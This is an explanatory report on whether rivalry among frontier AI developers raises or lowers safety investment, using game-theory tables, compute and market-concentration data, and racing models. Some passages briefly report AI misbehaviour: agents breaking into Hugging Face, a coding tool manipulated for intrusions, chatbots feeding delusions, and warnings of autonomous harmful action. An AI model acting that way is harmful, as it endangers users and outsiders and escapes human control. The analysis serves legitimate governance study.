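# Does competition make frontier AI developers safer when compute and data are unequally shared?

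## What would it mean for competition to discipline safety?

Competition between companies usually brings buyers cheaper and better products, and in some trades safer ones. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, institutions and incentives steer artificial intelligence, disagree about whether it also makes the most capable AI systems safer. The few companies that build those systems have very unequal amounts of computing power, data and money. Some researchers argue that rivalry makes each company more careful, because one with a dangerous product loses customers and staff and is held liable in court. This is called market discipline, which means pressure on a firm to be safe that comes from customers, courts, insurers, investors, staff or rivals, without a specific safety rule. Others argue that rivalry makes each company hurry, and that testing is among the first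 things it cuts.

### The developers and what they spend

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok, are trying to catch up. Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* described a cycle in which one company catches up and another then retakes the lead. El Periódico's June guide, *Quién es quién en la carrera* (2026), listed thirteen developers, six American, six Chinese and one from the European Union. Several of the Chinese firms release open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. The best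 open-weight models scored 44 in September on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, while the leaders scored 53, according to figures that The Code reproduced. The capability gap is the distance between the leading developer and the next one.

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well, then adjusts them further using human ratings and automatically graded tasks. The model learns from data. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models, limits how much it can learn and how many customers it can serve. Developers need capital to pay for both long before any sales. Safety researchers also need compute for their experiments, so they draw on the same chips as the product teams. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might fall behind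 its competitors if it could not secure enough compute or failed to allocate it well across its workloads, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Safety investment is the compute, staff and time that a developer spends, and the sales it forgoes, to lower the chance that its systems cause harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early and still useful account of it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which counts testing during development, study of a system's social effects before release, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails. Developers now also run classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and replies), monitor use and check who their customers are. Anthropic conceded in its share prospectus that people may get around such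 measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Part of the cost of safety is visible as spending on salaries and chips. The rest is harder to see because it comes from what a company didn't do, such as launching a month earlier or building a facial recognition product. Safety measures can also reduce performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars limits their speed. The safety-performance trade-off is the extent to which making a system more capable makes it harder or more expensive to keep safe. When this trade-off is steep, a developer in a hurry has more to gain by skimping on safety.

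### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Some failures hurt the customers who use the product. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, could not answer a factual question, they guessed 59% and 55% of the time. Intruders could also steal users' personal data, one of the risks in the prospectus that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes chatbots that fed users' delusions and gave medical advice that proved fatal.

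Outside harm falls on people who may never have dealt with the developer. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases. The prospectus also covers weapons and loss of control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." A hazard externality is the part of the harm from a developer's risky conduct that falls on others, so that the developer does not count it.

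Ordinary competition treats the two kinds very differently. In the economics of product safety, which Askell and colleagues summarise, buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one pay less for the dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to fix it. This works only if the buyer can see the danger and would suffer from it. Both conditions roughly hold for unreliable output, since a law firm that catches invented citations can switch supplier within the week. Data security is harder for a buyer to judge, though the buyer still cares about it. When a model is used in a cyberattack on a hospital, the harm doesn't fall on the buyer, and better information doesn't help because the hospital isn't the one choosing the model. Market discipline is weaker still against misuse, because the attacker is also a customer and sees the safeguard as a defect, while honest customers notice it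 mainly when the model occasionally refuses a request.

Some safety measures, however, protect both the buyer and other people. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the car. A driver who pays for good brakes also protects pedestrians. Some AI safety measures have the same effect. OpenAI advertises its model's alignment, meaning how well it keeps to what people intend, as a reason to give it more work. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also reports a test modelled on the incident in which its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Businesses and the public both want agents that stay within their instructions. Few customers have a reason to pay for other precautions, such as screening for help with biological weapons.

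### How rivalry could raise safety, and how it could lower it

The most obvious way competition could make developers safer is through customers, and Anthropic does court businesses by stressing how careful it is. Liability also gives developers a reason to avoid harming people who aren't their customers, because a court can make them pay compensation. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it would pay the smallest share of the damage in the worst accidents. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

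Reputational damage can spread beyond the developer responsible. A developer whose model causes a disaster will suffer for it, but Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving *any* frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it also knows that they would share the harm from its own carelessness.

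Staff matter because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about the effects of their work. The State of AI, a news site, reports that one employee joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. One case proves little, but it illustrates how a safety reputation can attract staff while competition puts pressure on safety work.

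Competition may also improve safety through imitation. In a race to the top, each developer raises its safety standards because a rival has done so and gained by it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing (deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up) and for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded that "we will do the same" on the evaluators, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Copying that step was easy compared with slowing down, and both companies released new products in the first week of October.

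The main force in the other direction is first-mover advantage, the extra market share, data or profit that goes to whoever develops or releases first. An early firm can keep customers because switching is troublesome, and can secure scarce chips and researchers before others do. Its lead may turn into entrenchment, where its position keeps others from catching up. Developers plainly behave as if speed matters. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November. But the advantage is an assumption, since late entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite work finding that this often outweighs the benefit of being first, and they offered their own argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

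In those cases, one company trims its testing to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim their testing too. The order ends up much the same, but all the systems are riskier. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer invests less in safety because its rivals do or might. Some of this response can be written down in advance as a competitor clause, a provision in a company's safety policy that lets it relax safeguards if a rival has released a comparable, less protected model. Drug companies also gain by being early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race in this way. They answer that regulation, liability and informed buyers already make drug companies pay for most of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety to one people accept.

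The second force is shared harm, since a developer that bears a tenth of the damage will buy too little protection even if it has no rivals. The third is thin margins. El Periódico gave an estimate that OpenAI would lose about $14 billion in 2026, and a firm that depends on its next funding round cannot easily delay a launch. Anthropic, by contrast, held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company that rich can afford safety staff, though it may still be short of chips.

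### Is competition the culprit, or the externality?

Allan Dafoe, whom 80,000 Hours identified as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, made the pessimistic case early, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race face a strong incentive to "cut corners".

A reader objected that competition often improves safety. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety, and customers pay extra for it. The reader agreed that competition would degrade safety in AI, but attributed this to externalities. If advanced AI endangered only its developers and their customers, the reader argued, there would be no great problem. Someone else pointed out that carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The reader replied that only 2% of Ford buyers had paid $27 for the belts, so the manufacturers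 were giving people what they wanted. This reply defends the argument, but it implies that market discipline is exactly as strong as customers' own concern for safety.

Dafoe answered that the two of them meant different things by "safety". Developers will pursue any safety that helps them win anyway, as part of improving performance, so "safety" here means only what they still neglect after doing so. Under this definition, competition can rarely be shown to improve safety, because any precaution it rewards no longer counts. The definition helps identify what markets neglect, but it is a poor basis for judging how much safety they provide.

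Dafoe's other point, which does not depend on the definition, is that competitive pressure can be measured by how much a little more effort raises a firm's chance of winning when its rival's effort is held fixed. Extra effort makes no difference in a lottery, or for a firm that is hopelessly behind or safely ahead. When two firms are level, a little more effort can decide the result, and each may rationally accept more danger *to itself* to keep up. There is an externality here too, but it harms the rival, whose chance of winning falls as the other firm's rises.

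### Two firms, one table

A small example with invented numbers shows how far each side is right. Firms A and B share a market worth 100. Each firm either spends 10 on safety or cuts it. If both make the same choice, each sells 50. If only one cuts safety, it launches sooner and sells 70, leaving 30 to the other. A firm that cuts safety causes expected harm of 100 (say, a 1% chance of damage worth 10,000) and bears 20% of that itself through lost customers, lawsuits and fines. So a firm that cuts alone ends up with 70 − 20 = 50. In each cell, A's result comes first.

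| Each firm bears 20% of the harm it causes | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **A cuts** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

A and B each gain 10 by cutting, whatever the other does. So both cut, and each gets 30 instead of the 40 it would have had if neither had cut. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Outsiders bear expected harm of 160.

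Now raise the share that each firm bears from 20% to 40%, and leave every other number alone.

| Each firm bears 40% of the harm it causes | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 40, 40 | 20, 30 |
| **A cuts** | 30, 20 | 10, 10 |

Each firm is now better off by 10 if it invests in safety, whatever its rival does, so both invest, even though they compete as hard as before. A firm switches to investing when it bears more than 30% of the harm, because its share of the harm is then greater than the 10 it would save in safety costs plus the 20 in sales it would take from its rival by cutting safety.

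This partly supports the critic. But without rivalry, when each firm sells 50 whatever it does, the threshold drops to 10%, so firms bearing 20% of the harm would have invested. Dafoe's case arises if the harm is only 25 and falls entirely on the firm that causes it, so that no outsider is hurt. Cutting the precaution still gains a firm 30 and costs it 25, so both firms cut, even though a precaution costing 10 would have prevented damage of 25.

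In the first table, trusting the rival to invest does not give a firm a reason to invest. Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that the rival invests. A firm should invest if *p* × (its result when both invest) + (1 − *p*) × (its result when it invests alone) is larger than the corresponding sum for cutting. Investing yields 40 if the rival invests and 20 if it cuts, while cutting yields 50 and 30, so the condition fails for every *p*. If a clean record across the industry won each firm another 15 in sales, mutual investment would pay each firm 55, and investing would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeds two thirds. Both investing and both cutting would then be equilibria. Transparency between rivals can help in this case, because which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

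The share of harm that a firm bears depends partly on the law and partly on the firm's own governing structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct. On paper, this moves the firm towards the second table. The practical effect is open to doubt, and thezvi read the same filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

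Real developers also compete repeatedly, which favours restraint because a firm that cuts safety today can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues thought that one-shot tables tend to be too pessimistic for this reason, though they added that very rapid progress would bring the contest closer to a single round. A and B also have the same sales and the same cost of safety in the table, which is not true of any two frontier developers.

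## How unequal is access to compute, data and capital, and does a lead last?

Compute is the easiest difference between frontier developers to measure. Developers seldom publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates the number from their power capacity, spending and data centres. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

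| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft and Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Parent company owns them |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since 2026 from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Parent company owns most and rents some |
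| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | Parent company's data centres |

OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI and about one and a half times as much as Anthropic. Epoch AI was almost certain that Anthropic trailed OpenAI, but could not tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind led. It had not yet covered the Chinese developers. The figures are also a year old and may be out of date, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

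### Renting from rivals

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly a quarter of the total. DeepMind used between a third and a half of Google's share, and Google rents out much of the rest or runs its other products on it. Google could in principle move this remaining compute to its own researchers as contracts expire. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a comparable reserve.

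Both of those companies rent nearly all their compute, and several of their suppliers build competing models. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with very rich technology companies, "many of which develop their own competitive AI models", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might restrict its access or raise the price, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?*.

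Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is the oddest, because SpaceX also makes Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

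OpenAI depends on Microsoft in a similar way. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft also held 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. OpenAI has since spread its orders among more companies. WTOP's *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reported that Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in 2025, and that by November of that year OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations, many of them with Oracle and the investment group SoftBank.

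### Capital, commitments and the price of a model

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. An amended filing on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion through 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that half of this, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace, so the company has to keep growing fast to pay for what it has ordered.

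According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company Anthropic will owe the most is Broadcom, which makes Google's chips and will lease equipment worth $161 billion. Next are Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion). The total excludes a further $125–150 billion of Google chips and more than $20 billion of AMD chips because those deals have no fixed dollar amount.

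These are promises to pay, and the amount of money in hand is much smaller. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. By thezvi's estimate, it had raised $141 billion from investors by the time it filed its prospectus. It offered about $81 billion in shares when it listed on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor news site. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and it can also draw on its advertising profits.

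Suppliers fill part of the gap with credit. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Broadcom has also promised to cover part of lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying its leases, which could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. So a start-up without chips or profits can still get chips and money if a chip supplier badly wants the order.

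A single training run costs far less than these sums suggest. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that training cost $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for V3, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Du found no significant difference between American and Chinese firms in the price of a unit of computation. V3 was cheaper because its design needed less than a hundredth as much computation as GPT-4.5.

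Both figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Runs can also fail. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. Followers need less compute partly because they can skip many of these experiments if they already know which design works.

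### Why measures of concentration disagree

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Ten equal firms score 1,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Most of the published figures for AI come from Du and from Akimitsu (2026), an economist's study of the whole supply chain published in *Artificial Intelligence*.

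| What the shares are shares of | HHI | Who calculated or compiled it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | Akimitsu | How good each model is and how many people use it |
| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | Akimitsu | All use through other channels |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 (top three firms: 63%) | 1,410 | Akimitsu | Chips that owners keep for themselves, and the split between AI and ordinary computing |
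| Inference services, early 2026 | 2,086, down from 4,558 in early 2023 | Du | Who has the means to build the next model |
| Frontier models by country, 2026 | 5,539, up from 2,977 in 2023 | Akimitsu | Competition between firms in the same country |

The lowest figure counts models, so a developer that releases five modest systems in a year counts for more than one that releases a single system used by a billion people. It shows that many organisations can build something near the frontier, but not that they divide the business evenly. An OECD report similarly found that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

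Usage is easy to observe on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, but this figure does not measure their share of the world market. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but rejected them because the service's customers are a limited group and its figures lean towards models that are hard to reach elsewhere.

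Du's index for inference, the running of finished models for customers, shows the steepest fall in concentration. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in eighteen months. Du calls the resulting index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", based on the old threshold of 2,500, but it still counts as high under the present threshold. The four largest firms kept 81% of the market.

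Among ordinary consumers, use may even be becoming more concentrated. Fideres, an economic consultancy, found that the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% of use in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The two results are compatible because programmers can send a request to whichever model is cheapest that day, while people with a favourite app mostly don't switch between models this way.

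The country figure needs the most care. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of roughly 4,040. The higher figure for 2026 rests on only 23 models, released up to July. A rise in the country index also has no direct bearing on whether OpenAI has to fear competition from Anthropic, since both are American.

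None of these indices measures the compute each developer can use, which is what limits frontier research. The table of chips allows a rough estimate of the HHI for compute. If the five American developers in the table were the whole market, it would be about 2,200, which is concentrated but far from a monopoly.

Monopoly is common further up the supply chain. According to Akimitsu, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and one firm, ASML, makes every machine that prints the most advanced chips. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted business relationships instead of sales and also found compute more concentrated than models or data. These bottlenecks affect all developers, but not equally, because Google designs its own chips and developers with long-standing contracts get their deliveries first.

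### What could make a lead last

The most familiar reason to expect a lasting lead is that a developer pays training costs once, however many customers it serves. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could. Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it spent at least 36 cents on training, research and internal use for each dollar of revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend at least $3.60 for each dollar of its own revenue to match that spending.

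Korinek and Vipra developed the argument in *AI monopolies*, a later paper in *Economic Policy*. They argued that large developers gain from scale in data and talent as well as compute, and have growing reasons to merge with firms such as chip makers, data suppliers and makers of consumer products. A developer that owned the best chips or the main office software could keep rivals from reaching customers even if the rivals' models were better. Korinek and Vipra therefore wanted antitrust authorities to make sure that newcomers could still challenge the leader.

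Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* outlines how RAND, an American research organisation, drew up general criteria for a natural monopoly in 2024, adapted them to the way developers make models, and applied them to the market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The market has not behaved like a natural monopoly since then. In a natural monopoly, small firms drop out because their costs per customer are too high, but the number of AI developers has grown fivefold. Anthropic was the small rival in the first half of 2025, when it spent at least $1.03 on training, research and internal use for each dollar it took in. Investors kept it going, and this reliance on investors weakens the case against a natural monopoly. OpenAI had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the market may shrink quickly if investors lose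 patience.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the natural-monopoly theory outright. They add that some market power may be useful, because firms are more willing to fund an invention when they expect to profit from it. They also argue that breaking up the industry could raise prices in the long run.

#### Data from users, publishers and practice

The owner of a popular product can learn from its users' conversations what people want and where the model fails. A better model then attracts more users. This feedback made search engines hard to displace, and language models may work the same way. Large technology companies also own data that others can't buy. The Institute for New Economic Thinking published an argument that public text on the internet is running out, which favours firms with stores of their users' writing. Google and Meta have the most obvious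 advantage.

Newcomers must buy or license such material, and the legal cost of taking it without permission has risen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual survey of what developers disclose, cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A settlement that large would bankrupt most start-ups, but a firm with $130 billion in the bank can absorb it.

Goldstein and Salib think this advantage is fading. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The scarce resource is a good set of simulated tasks, which a company can build without owning a social network. This weakens the argument that data is a barrier, but inequality remains because running millions of attempts takes compute, and designing the tasks takes money and skilled staff.

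Outsiders can hardly check which view is right, because developers disclose less about their training data than they used to, even when they publish their models. Longpre and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, the main library of open models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

#### AI that speeds up its owner's research

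A leading developer can use its best model to help build the next one before anyone else has access to it, and its lead grows if that model saves its researchers time. Anthropic has made this its central plan. According to thezvi, its prospectus describes "closing the loop", so that AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This use of AI also makes chips more valuable, because a developer with too few researchers can speed up just by buying processors once AI does more of the research.

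In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models this loop together with a slower one and asks when a head start becomes irreversible dominance. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, hardware and deployment (how widely each puts AI to work). The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these gaps reinforce one another, so that they widen over time and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance.

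A stripped-down version, without hardware and with invented numbers, shows how. Let *x* be the gap in technology and *z* the gap in deployment. Each shrinks by itself as the follower copies and invests, and each grows because of the other:

- yearly change in *x* = −*a* × *x* + *b* × *z*
- yearly change in *z* = −*c* × *z* + *d* × *x*

*a* and *c* measure catching up, *b* is what the leader learns from wider use, and *d* is the extra use that better technology brings. The gaps close if *a* × *c* is larger than *b* × *d* and widen if it is smaller. Suppose both gaps start equal and *a* and *c* are 0.2. If *b* and *d* are 0.1, both gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If *b* and *d* are 0.3, both grow by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies as quickly as before. In the special case where AI speeds up research, *a* turns negative and the technology gap widens even without the effect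 of deployment.

In Sytsma's full model, limited hardware can either narrow or widen the lead. A shortage of chips holds the leader back at first, but the leader can use its higher income to buy more of them than the follower can. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, and some ended in convergence while others ended in runaway dominance. A follower that acted early did much better than one that waited, and acting achieved little once AI was driving its own improvement.

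Sytsma's model shows that a lasting lead is possible, but not that it is likely. It covers rival economies in a world where AI can replace all human labour and nobody loses control of it. A company in San Francisco should find it easier to catch up with a local rival than one bloc of countries would with another, because staff change employers, both companies can rent from the same cloud, and dissatisfied customers can switch. But investors can also leave the follower for the leader much faster than a country's savings would, which would make catching up harder.

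#### Customers and cloud partners

Switching between developers looks easy at present. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills stay fixed. By Du's measure, OpenAI has lost nearly half its market share, which also suggests that business customers do leave. Switching may get harder as companies build their procedures around one developer's agents and let those agents collect years of records, but for now the difficulty of switching protects a consumer app better than a model that programmers reach by a line of code.

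Cloud partnerships constrain a developer more. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the shortfall, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may invest another $20 billion, though its shares carry no votes. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

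These contracts worked against entrenchment by lifting Anthropic, a company with no data centres, into the leading group. But they also took up chips and power that a later entrant would need, and they gave three competitors a say in what Anthropic pays. Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing its own equipment, which partner companies would house and supply with power, but that option is open only to a company that can commit $125 billion to five-year leases.

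### What wears a lead away

Followers can learn from the leader's published research and by hiring its staff, who know which experiments failed. But a rich leader can hire too, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking counts the scarcity of top researchers as a barrier to entry. Staff who change jobs therefore spread knowledge mostly among the firms that can afford to compete for them.

Poorer firms can also use distillation. A follower sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without access to the stronger model's parameters. The answers replace much expensive human writing and trial and error, and if they include the stronger model's reasoning, the follower's model can learn that too. But distillation transfers only what the follower's questions cover, requires a fairly capable model to start from, and cannot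 by itself put the follower ahead of the leader. The leader can also watch for suspicious accounts or withhold its best model, which it may want to do for safety reasons anyway.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier reflects all of these factors. Epoch AI put it at about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so four months is also a fair estimate of how far China trails. That estimate would be too high if a Chinese developer were keeping a better model to itself. It could also be too low, because it compares only released models, and the American leaders may have better ones running internally. No one has separated how much distillation shortens the lag from how much the followers' own research does, so it's unclear how much the lag would grow if the leaders stopped the copying.

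Open weights spread a capability further once it exists, and no supplier can withdraw them. Longpre and colleagues found that among models less than a year old, Chinese ones accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones for 15.8%. Google, Meta and OpenAI had dominated downloads a few years before.

Prices have fallen even faster than leads have shrunk. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (word fragments) in 2020, and by early 2025 Google was selling a much better model for 10 cents. Du estimates that prices halve about every 13 months for the cheapest class of model and every 19 months for the middle class, but there is hardly any pattern for the most advanced class. Developers charge a great deal for a new ability until a rival offers it too, as when DeepSeek priced its reasoning model at 55 cents in early 2025 against OpenAI's $15. OpenAI cut its prices by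 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% that September.

Yet Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, Tom's Hardware estimates. This is because many customers pay for the newest model and drop it soon afterwards. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled over half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. A four-month lead is enough for a developer to earn most of its income, as long as it has the compute to get ahead again before competitors catch up.

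## Do more competitors make each developer less careful?

When the leader is only a few months ahead, several developers have a realistic chance of releasing the next leading model. Many people who study the industry think this makes all of them less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. That warning applies even if a developer has only one rival, and it is harder to say whether a fourth developer makes things worse than a third did. Researchers can't settle this by comparing industries, because there is only one frontier AI industry, so they have mostly turned to game theory. Their answers depend heavily on what they assume a developer can gain by hurrying.

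### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

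A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a success is worth 1 to the winner. Each losing team receives 1 − *e* from a rival's success, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity depends largely on how much the losers miss out on.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and let Δ be the leader's lead over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning like that is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can add precautions until these two amounts are equal, which gives

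*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

or complete safety if the lead is larger than *e*. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 pays for a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 cuts that chance to 20%. If the best two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions at all.

This formula does not include a third team that trails the runner-up. Extra teams still raise the average risk, because each is another draw from the same range, and more draws shrink the leader's average lead over the runner-up. With *n* teams, that lead is *μ* ÷ (*n* + 1).

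Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas at an enmity of 0.5. By dropping its precautions, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when *μ* is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when *μ* is 5.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
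|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In one row of the table, where capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 3% to 1%. Yet teams skimp on safety more readily when there are five, doing so if their capability is below 3 rather than 1.5. The risk still falls because only the weaker teams skimp, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

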